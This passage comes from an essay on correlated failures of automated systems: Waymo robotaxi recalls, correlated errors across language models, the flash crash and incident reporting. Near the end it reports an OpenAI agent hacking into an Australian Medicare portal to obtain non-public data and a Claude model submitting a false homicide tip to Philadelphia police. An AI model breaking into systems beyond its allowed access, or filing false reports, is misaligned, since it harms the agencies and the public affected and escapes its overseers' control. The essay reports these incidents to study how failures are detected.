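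Smith called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already urged companies and regulators to plan for remote workers being overwhelmed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time". As with the railway signal that showed white when its red glass fell out, engineers could have found the weakness by asking what would happen if the lights failed across a large area.

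Waymo announced changes within three days. By the end of January it had an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that its cars would need less confirmation. These changes address the cause the company identified. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised but declined to say how many remote workers it had per car or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge it could now handle.

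In the next jam, on 4 July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco kept Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Human drivers can run out of charge in a traffic jam too, but they don't all have the same battery and charging policy.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Waymo's cars run one company's software, while AI agents use language models from many companies. If those models made different mistakes, the agents' failures would be more like those of human drivers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had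 chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

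Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and two models with nothing in common might both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their figure also leaves out every question that only one of the models got wrong, so it isn't the *r* in the formula. It shows that models fail in similar ways, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together.

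*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. It compared the forecasts of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. If the models' errors are that similar, asking a second or third model adds little information.

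In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so the right one was often outvoted.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate job applicants. They simulated 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3 per cent would have received no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). With the models, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every job, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily a mistake. But an applicant whom one model misjudged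 was much less likely to find another that judged them correctly than if the rankings had been independent.

These studies mostly tested models' answers rather than agents' actions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied agents trading in a financial market and found that two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Whether two models belonged to the same company's family of models didn't predict how correlated their errors were, whereas Kim and colleagues had found that it made some difference. Both studies suggest that buying agents from several developers gives less protection than it seems to. The trading experiment was simpler than a real market, where other traders and exchange rules could make the effect larger or smaller.

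### What sameness is good for

Agents that run the same software can also share good conventions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models make much more similar choices than people do, even when they gain nothing by matching. That similarity helps agents in meeting-place puzzles like Schelling's. Waymo's cars all followed the four-way-stop rule at most of San Francisco's dark signals and crossed without trouble. Similarity is less useful when agents need to do different things. For example, the two Waymo cars at a narrow passage each tried to let the other through.

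Human drivers benefit from both shared rules and separate judgment, since they all keep to the same side of the road but each judges distances and odd-looking tow trucks independently. Agents could in principle do the same if developers agreed on a few rules for how agents deal with one another and kept everything else about their systems different. Agreeing on the rules is probably easier than keeping the systems different, because developers can write rules down. Human drivers make different mistakes without anyone designing them to, but developers who train similar models on similar data would have to work to make their agents' mistakes differ.

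Shared software also makes repair easier. Waymo began sending out its fix for the towed-pickup error nine days after the crashes and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024. This helps most when failures are correlated, because one fix can correct the same fault in every copy. But a bad update could put a new fault into every copy, which is a reason to send each update to a few cars first. Waymo's later recalls, over school buses and freeways, are a harder test of whether such repairs last.

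A large correlated failure is at least hard to overlook. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some stuck in the middle of the road. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure". China then suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). A hundred separate breakdowns over a year would probably not have led to these restrictions.

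### Learning from the flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of automated systems failing together and regulators learning from it. Exchanges already had circuit breakers that halted all trading if the whole market fell severely. Many individual shares fell sharply in the crash, but the market as a whole didn't fall far enough to trigger the circuit breakers.

Regulators responded quickly. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists a first report on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, and a fuller one at the end of September. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved sharply within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes. The trial began with shares in the S&P 500 index, and a year later it covered every share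 in the national market system.

That rule paused trading only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could stop all trading in a share. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, which the SEC approved in May 2012 and which took effect in April 2013. Exchanges now block trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the fall that triggers the first market-wide halt from 10 per cent to 7.

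On 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy caused heavy selling, and the new rules, meant to guard against a correlated failure, halted trading in more than 1,200 shares and funds. Differences in when and how exchanges responded made the disruption worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). The exchanges then worked to align their rules.

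The sequence supports the view that people can learn from correlated failures as well as from scattered ones. But regulators had unusual advantages, because trades leave detailed records and pass through a few exchanges that regulators supervise. AI agents that make private deals for thousands of separate firms may offer neither.

Markets can also pause without getting in anyone's way, but a stopped car is an obstacle, so a safe way to halt robotaxis has to include somewhere for them to go. On the night of the blackout, Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m., but San Francisco's reports of trouble with driverless cars were most frequent afterwards, between 6 and 8 p.m.

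## How fast lessons arrive and whether the repairs hold: the robotaxi record

Waymo updated its whole fleet within about a month of the crashes with the towed pickup, and few changes to the rules of the road have reached every driver so quickly. But someone has to discover the software's mistake before engineers can send an update, and then check whether the update stopped it. Both depend on how many miles the cars drive.

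### How many miles a lesson takes

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without killing anyone. Its true death rate may still be above zero, because a fairly dangerous fleet can be lucky for a while. If the rate is *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of a clean record is about e⁻ʳⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

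e⁻ʳⁿ = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Americans die on the road at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. A fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse. One death raises the 3 to about 4.7 and the distance to about 395 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At that rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded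 that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

Fleets have grown since then. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that the company had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about 2 million each week. At that pace, driving 250 million miles takes almost two and a half years.

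Waymo doesn't keep its software unchanged for anywhere near that long. If each version drives 20 million miles before it is replaced (ten weeks at the 2025 pace), a version with no deaths could still have a true death rate as high as 15 per 100 million miles, more than twelve times the national rate.

### When old miles still count

If thirteen versions each drove 20 million miles without a death, they would have 260 million miles in total, and the formula would put the upper bound on their average death rate at about 1.15 per 100 million miles. That bound also covers the newest version if it is at least as safe as the average of all thirteen, which is true if no update made the cars less safe. If the newest update might have made them more dangerous, the only direct evidence about that version is its own 20 million miles.

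How much of the cars' old safety record still applies after an update depends on what the update changes. Correcting the map of one district in Phoenix doesn't change how the cars brake in Los Angeles, so the old record there is still good. A change to how the cars predict other road users' movements could affect nearly everything they do. Replaying old situations on the new software preserves some of the old evidence, but only for situations engineers have recorded or thought to simulate.

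Common mistakes are much easier to learn from than deaths because they happen far more often per mile. If a car breaks a rule once every million miles, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week will break it about twice a week.

### The school-bus fault

Drivers in most of the United States must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta reached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, says it learned of this from the media and opened its investigation on 17 October. It had one report, but given how far Waymo's cars were driving, it thought similar incidents had very probably happened before.

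Waymo explained the cause in its software recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which formally notified the regulator of the defect. The cars already had a feature to stop them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. A car would now stop for a school bus, decide that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing. The problem had not appeared in millions of miles on earlier software because the feature caused it only in combination with the new predictions.

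The authorities issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. At the national death rate, it would drive about 83 million miles per death. The lesson about buses therefore arrived roughly 70 times as fast as a lesson about deaths would.

The first known incident still came after most of the fleet had the new software. Waymo didn't deploy the August release broadly until mid-September, and the incident happened on 22 September. If a tenth of the fleet had carried the release during the four weeks before that, those cars would have driven about 800,000 miles and had roughly an even chance of getting no citation. Sending an update to a few cars first is a good way to catch frequent faults, but it can easily miss one this rare.

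Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while looking into a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. By comparison, engineers took about sixty years to correct the yellow-light formula for turning drivers. On 2 December Waymo's safety board decided to conduct a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

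### Did the school-bus repair hold?

In early December Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then the fully updated fleet had been driving for less than three weeks and had covered about 5 million miles. Even with no incidents over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would have ruled out only rates above 0.6 per million miles, and the rate before the update was about 0.84. So Waymo's confidence must have rested mainly on its own tests.

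The school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish sending it out until the 17th. The district also asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who runs the regulator's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall. The district said Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

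On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. The November update instructed cars not to prioritize clearing the way over waiting for a bus, but that doesn't help if a remote worker reports that there is no bus to wait for.

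On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, which examines whether a repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the query covers 2,895 vehicles and lists 19 violations that the Austin district documented and six in Atlanta. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which summarises the regulator's filing, adds that the total is confidential and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

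The regulator said that most of the incidents came after the update, but the period after the update was also much longer. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known incident, and the query came about fifty weeks after that. Perhaps 35 of those fifty weeks fell in term time, when school buses were running. If the cars drove equally far each week, an update that changed nothing would have been followed by about 4.4 times as many incidents as came before it. Most incidents would still come after the update unless it cut the rate by more than about three quarters. The fleet was also growing, so the true threshold is higher. The regulator's statement is consistent with an update that removed 70 per cent of the incidents and with one that removed none.

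Waymo's remark about March narrows this down. If all the later incidents happened by the end of that month, they fell within about sixteen school weeks, only twice as long as the earlier period. On that assumption, the rate roughly halved if the incidents were split almost evenly between the two periods, but did not fall at all if two thirds of them came after the update.

Waymo reports no citations in the roughly twenty school weeks since March. The previous autumn's rate would have produced more than thirty. If the report is accurate, some change worked, perhaps later software or better instructions for remote workers. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so the cars may still have passed some buses without being cited. On this evidence, the November update was at best a partial repair, and a fuller one took until spring. That is still fast for road safety, but it took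 roughly six months from the first incident rather than eight weeks.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, and here the later repair doesn't seem to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first cases. On 11 April 2026 one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into planned construction, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In those cases the software failed to recognise the construction or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

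Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, with systems produced as far back as March 2022, so the cause probably wasn't a single bad update. The repair made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo began sending it out on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

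The next recall filing, described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Those three probably involved the cars that entered construction works on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that entry to 5 November, but 9 November fits the rest of the reporting better. According to Rivers, the day after the Burlingame incident a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

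California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November and announced the ban on the 17th. It judged the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents, so it had concluded that they were not enough. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it had also restricted freeway driving elsewhere and that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California that year.

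On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It was still working on the remedy for the first. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November, before filing it. The update is too recent to know whether it has worked.

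Adjusting for the size of the fleet doesn't show that the June repair worked. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, when the fleet had 3,871 cars, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, when it had 4,488. The daily rate per car therefore fell by about 30 per cent. The real change could easily be larger or smaller, because Waymo hasn't published how far its cars drove on freeways in either period, and it kept many of them off freeways for part of the spring.

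Thirteen incidents are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they happened on only three days and the cars shared the same software. A quiet July may have meant the repair was working, or only that few cars had encountered the kind of closure they handled badly.

The three groups of failures differed. In Phoenix the cars missed signs, in May they drove between cones, and Waymo describes the autumn cases as arising in unusual circumstances. Each repair may have fixed the cases that engineers had seen and left others. A human driver who has once driven into roadworks by mistake probably learns more generally to stay out of any place where people are digging up the road.

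California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. But KQED reports that the ban covers testing as well as service, so Waymo can't collect that evidence on the state's freeways. It will have to rely on simulation, closed tracks or freeways elsewhere. Keeping the cars away from roadworks protects the workers, but it also prevents Waymo from learning about roadworks by driving past them.

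### Counting the cars

Press reports differ on how many cars each recall covered. The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, the number from the June recall. Rivers gives 4,488, from the November documents. NHTSA's other filings show how quickly the fleet grew. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 cars with software from before November 2024, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), for a fault on flooded roads, lists 3,791.

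| Filing | What the number covers | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cars with software from before November 2024 | 1,212 |
| October 2025 | Estimate for the first school-bus investigation | 2,000 |
| December 2025 | School-bus recall | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Flooded-road recall | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction recall | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls | 4,488 |

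The numbers cover slightly different groups of cars. The November count, for example, includes Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, while the recalls of December 2025 and June 2026 covered only the fifth. But the fleet clearly grew by about half between December 2025 and November 2026. If each car drove as far as before, a fault that occurred just as often per mile would have produced about 50% more incidents.

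The rate of failures per mile matters to a pedestrian who meets one robotaxi, but a fire chief cares about the city's weekly total. Claims Journal links to reports from October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. At that size, the failure rate would have to fall by more than three quarters to keep the weekly number of failures where it is now.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

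Despite these faults, the crash record suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall. By September 2026, the company was reporting 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats.

Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, explain how the company makes such comparisons in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They used the crashes that Waymo had to report to the regulator up to January 2025 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas, excluding freeways, and adjusted for the streets where Waymo's cars drove and for injuries never reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians.

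Waymo's cars clearly have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but such crashes are so rare that the exact percentage reduction is uncertain. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had two, the reduction would be 95 per cent. But chance alone could produce a count of two if the true average were anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be as small as 82 per cent.

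Waymo has driven too few miles for a confident comparison of its death rate with that of human drivers. At 2 million miles a week, it would have passed 200 million miles by the summer of 2026, a distance in which average American driving causes about 2.4 deaths. City streets also have a different death rate from the national average, which mostly reflects other kinds of road.

The result also depends on which human drivers the robotaxis are compared with. The police records include drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. That comparison is sensible for a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries, but sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be harder to beat. Kusano and colleagues left out freeways, so their result doesn't show how safe the cars are beside freeway roadworks.

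A figure like 95 per cent also averages over many versions of the software. If an update made the cars worse, the figure could stay almost unchanged for months, because the new version would account for only a small share of the miles.

Crash rates leave out violations that don't cause a collision, and this omission matters most for judging the repairs. None of the 12 school-bus citations involved a collision, and Waymo reported none from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. The cars could have passed hundreds of school buses without changing the crash statistics, as long as they hit nobody. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, though no school bus was involved. The child ran out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026).

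So the cars can be much safer than people on average and still be bad at something most people manage. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, as five did in Austin that January morning, but they seldom stop correctly and then drive on as a courtesy to the bus driver.

### What changes for general AI agents

An AI agent that books lorries, writes software and answers customers meets far more varied situations than a taxi does. Suppose a model completes 10 million tasks without a serious failure before its developer replaces it. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on its overall failure rate. If those tasks are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds, it has done each kind only 1,000 times, and the bound for any one kind is 3 in 1,000. In practice, people use agents very often for a few kinds of task and rarely for most others, so the bound for many kinds would be far higher.

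Agents have an advantage over cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once in simulated offices and warehouses, at little cost and without putting anyone at risk. The developer can then collect evidence about common tasks very quickly, as long as the simulation resembles the real work.

That evidence goes out of date sooner when models change faster. If a developer releases a new model after each fixed amount of progress, doubling the pace halves the time each model is in use. With the same number of tasks a week, each model then has half as many tasks on record, so the upper bound on its failure rate doubles.

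More use could make up for this, since people may give a better model more work. But they may also give it different work, for which the old record is a poor guide. A new model is usually a bigger change than Waymo's update of 20 August 2025, which altered how cars predicted other road users and led them to drive past school buses. Retraining a general model can change how it interprets instructions, how it treats silence and when it asks for help, all at once, so the developer has less reason to assume that untested behavior has stayed the same.

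Repairs to AI models can also be harder to deliver. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars in its school-bus recall and could update them without asking anyone. An AI developer can replace the copies of a model it runs itself, but its customers have written instructions and built software around the old version, and these may not work with the repaired one. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't recall those copies, and a haulage firm that downloaded one may keep using the faulty version for as long as it likes.

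## Who notices a failure, and what people do until the rule is fixed

A developer can't repair a fault that nobody has noticed. On the roads, people noticed faulty rules and worked around them until someone changed them. People may do much less of this for AI agents.

### How people settle who goes first

Most pedestrians seem to cross without any obvious signal from the driver, though road safety officials often advise them to make eye contact first. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, observed 701 encounters between pedestrians and approaching vehicles in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Two drivers flashed their headlights, none sounded the horn, and about 4 per cent made a hand gesture.

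People relied on movement instead. About 80 per cent of pedestrians slowed down or stopped before crossing, and 89 per cent looked towards the vehicle. At the five sites where drivers had priority, they still slowed for the pedestrian in about a fifth of encounters and stopped in about a tenth. At the one zebra crossing, where pedestrians had priority, 55 per cent of drivers stopped. Some of the other drivers may not have needed to stop, but people clearly had to work out a good deal that the written rule did not settle.

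Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their checklist after a trial run because observers couldn't tell when it had happened. Of the pedestrians they questioned afterwards, 27 per cent said they had made eye contact. *A qualitative focus groups study* cites other research in which 84 per cent said they tried to make it. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019) could reconcile these figures. It argues that pedestrians usually can't see an approaching driver's eyes, but that looking for them is itself a signal. This fits *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), which found that over 90 per cent of pedestrians showed they wanted to cross by paying visible attention to the traffic, mostly by looking at it. They nodded or gestured in only 15 per cent of cases, often to say thank you.

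Lee and colleagues studied roads with a limit of about 50 km/h and avoided the rush hour. They expect more gestures on slower streets and when road users get stuck. Drivers can get stuck on a narrow stretch of road in Braunschweig, Germany, where nobody has a defined right of way. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* analyses video of 100 encounters there in which drivers had to negotiate who would go first. Two Waymo cars blocked each other in a similar spot.

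A driver who slows down shows their intention gradually, so the other person can respond before either is committed. Software agents usually exchange finished messages instead. In the earlier loading bay example, one agent took silence as a yes and the other took it as a no, and nobody could see the misunderstanding until the lorry reached a closed gate.

### What a crash leaves behind

If nobody brakes in time, the crash leaves a lot of evidence, including a wreck and often witnesses. A police officer writes a report, insurers argue about who should pay, and a few cases go to court. The argument over payment is especially useful when two people have followed different rules, because somebody has to read both accounts, even if each person honestly says he did nothing wrong.

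Finnish researchers used evidence of this kind to find a fault in how drivers and cyclists shared the road. *Attention and expectation problems in bicycle-car collisions* (Rasanen and Summala, 1998) analysed 188 crashes from four cities, each of which a team of specialists had reconstructed in detail. In the most common type at bicycle crossings, a driver turning right while looking left for cars hit a cyclist coming from the right on a cycle track. Only 11 per cent of these drivers noticed the cyclist before the impact, while 68 per cent of the cyclists noticed the car. Of the cyclists who noticed, 92 per cent believed the driver would give way, as the law required. So in about 63 per cent of these crashes (0.68 × 0.92), the cyclist saw the car and expected the driver to give way.

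Rasanen and Summala linked such crashes to two-way cycle tracks and to the use of the general priority rule where those tracks cross a road. Finland changed the rules on right of way at bicycle crossings on 1 June 1997 to improve safety. *Car driver and bicyclist behavior at bicycle crossings under different priority regulations* (Rasanen et al., 1999) reports that drivers on stretches of road between junctions generally didn't give way to cyclists from the right before or after the change, so the new law made official what people there were already doing.

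In 1996, before the law, researchers published the finding about drivers looking left. That order fits the hopeful account of accident feedback but doesn't prove that the research prompted the law. The law also followed a convention that road users had worked out for themselves. To do so, it took priority away from cyclists, much as the rules of the 1920s had made pedestrians wait for cars.

Aviation has a clearer example of a rule that should have changed after a report but changed only after a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. When a controller cleared the crew for the approach, they thought they could descend at once, but the controller expected them to keep clear of high ground themselves. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach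 and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines. After the crash, regulators wrote a rule on how long pilots must hold their last assigned altitude, and in 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports from crews at every airline.

The pilots and controllers understood the same phrase differently, just as the haulier's and warehouse's agents understood silence differently. One company had discovered the mismatch in time, but the people who needed the warning worked for another.

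### How people hide a bad rule by coping with it

Before 1997, a Finnish cyclist who had priority but expected drivers to ignore it could wait and cross safely, and no record would show that the rule had failed. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* (Hydén, Svensson and Sakshaug, 2007) found that in Sweden, 30 per cent of drivers didn't give way to cyclists even where signs and road markings required it. Most of those encounters can't have ended in a crash, so cyclists must have been making up for the drivers' failure to give way.

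Suppose a rule leads to *c* conflicts a year, and people avert a share *s* of the crashes that would follow. The number left for the police to record is:

crashes = *c* × (1 − *s*)

One rule might cause 10,000 conflicts a year, and another 1,000. If people prevent 99.9 per cent of the first rule's conflicts from becoming crashes, and 99 per cent of the second's, each rule produces ten crashes a year. Somebody comparing crash records would think the rules equally good, although the first causes ten times as many conflicts.

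If software then replaces some of the drivers under the first rule, and the share of rescues falls from 99.9 to 99 per cent, crashes rise from ten a year to 100. In a sense the software would cause the extra 90, but it would also expose a bad rule that people had been compensating for. The red-light camera in Oregon exposed a badly timed yellow light in much the same way.

Blaming whoever broke a rule can also keep people from noticing that the rule is bad. After a crash, the police want to know who broke the law, and in the Finnish crashes it was the driver, who had to give way and didn't. That may be all a court needs to decide who pays, but it doesn't explain why so many drivers made the same mistake at the same kind of crossing, and fining them doesn't change the crossing. American policymakers spent about forty years blaming reckless drivers and jaywalkers before they gave much attention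 to the cars.

Coping also causes trouble when a newcomer doesn't know the local habit. If cyclists at some crossing always wait despite having priority, a visiting cyclist who doesn't wait may be hit. A driverless car that follows the written rule could have the same problem, and so could an AI agent that joins a market where the other agents no longer follow the published instructions.

### Two incidents that took nearly twelve weeks to reach the people affected

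AI agents have already shown how long a failure can go unnoticed when no person is watching. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

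The second incident happened on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

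| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds the incident | By 12 August | Late September |
| Developer contacts those affected | 10 September | 7 October |
| Days from the act to the contact | 83 | 81 |

Neither Australian officials nor the Philadelphia police had noticed anything before the companies contacted them. The tip was in the website's records, marked as spam, and had never gone to detectives. Marking it as spam prevented harm but also hid the failure, much as a cyclist who waits for a driver who should have stopped avoids a crash but leaves the driver's mistake unnoticed.

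Part of the delay came after OpenAI had noticed the incident. It had documented the Medicare incident at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, which was more than a third of the total delay. It then emailed its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, where government staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint about how long OpenAI took to reveal the breach.

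Both incidents did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the cases Anthropic had found as minimal. Serious harm would have been easier to notice, so mild incidents are a good test of whether anyone is looking for failures.

Both cases were errors by a single agent that no other agent had misunderstood, so they are evidence about how people detect failures, not about miscoordination. A failure between two companies' agents would probably be harder to find. OpenAI's records presumably showed its agent breaking into a server, which would look wrong to anyone who read them, but at the loading bay each firm's own log would look normal to that firm.

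At the loading bay, the lorry driver can find the foreman and ask for another slot. If he does this every week, neither firm may ever learn that its agent has a fault. When the whole exchange happens between computers, as it did on the Medicare portal, there may be nobody to improvise. A clerk taking the same request by telephone would probably have asked who was calling.

### What companies have to report

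Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies that make or run automated vehicles to report crashes. A 2025 amendment gives them five days to report serious ones, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. The order covers cars that contributed to a crash as well as cars that hit something. If robotaxis from two companies misread each other and collide, both companies must report, and the regulator can compare their accounts.

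But the order only requires companies to report crashes. If the same two robotaxis meet on a narrow street and each waits for the other to go, neither company has to report it. Companies also didn't have to report cars that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, which is why the regulator could first learn about one such case from the media. The cars that blocked San Francisco's streets during the blackout could delay an ambulance, and without a crash, the order wouldn't require a report.

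In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious harm to property or the environment;
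- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

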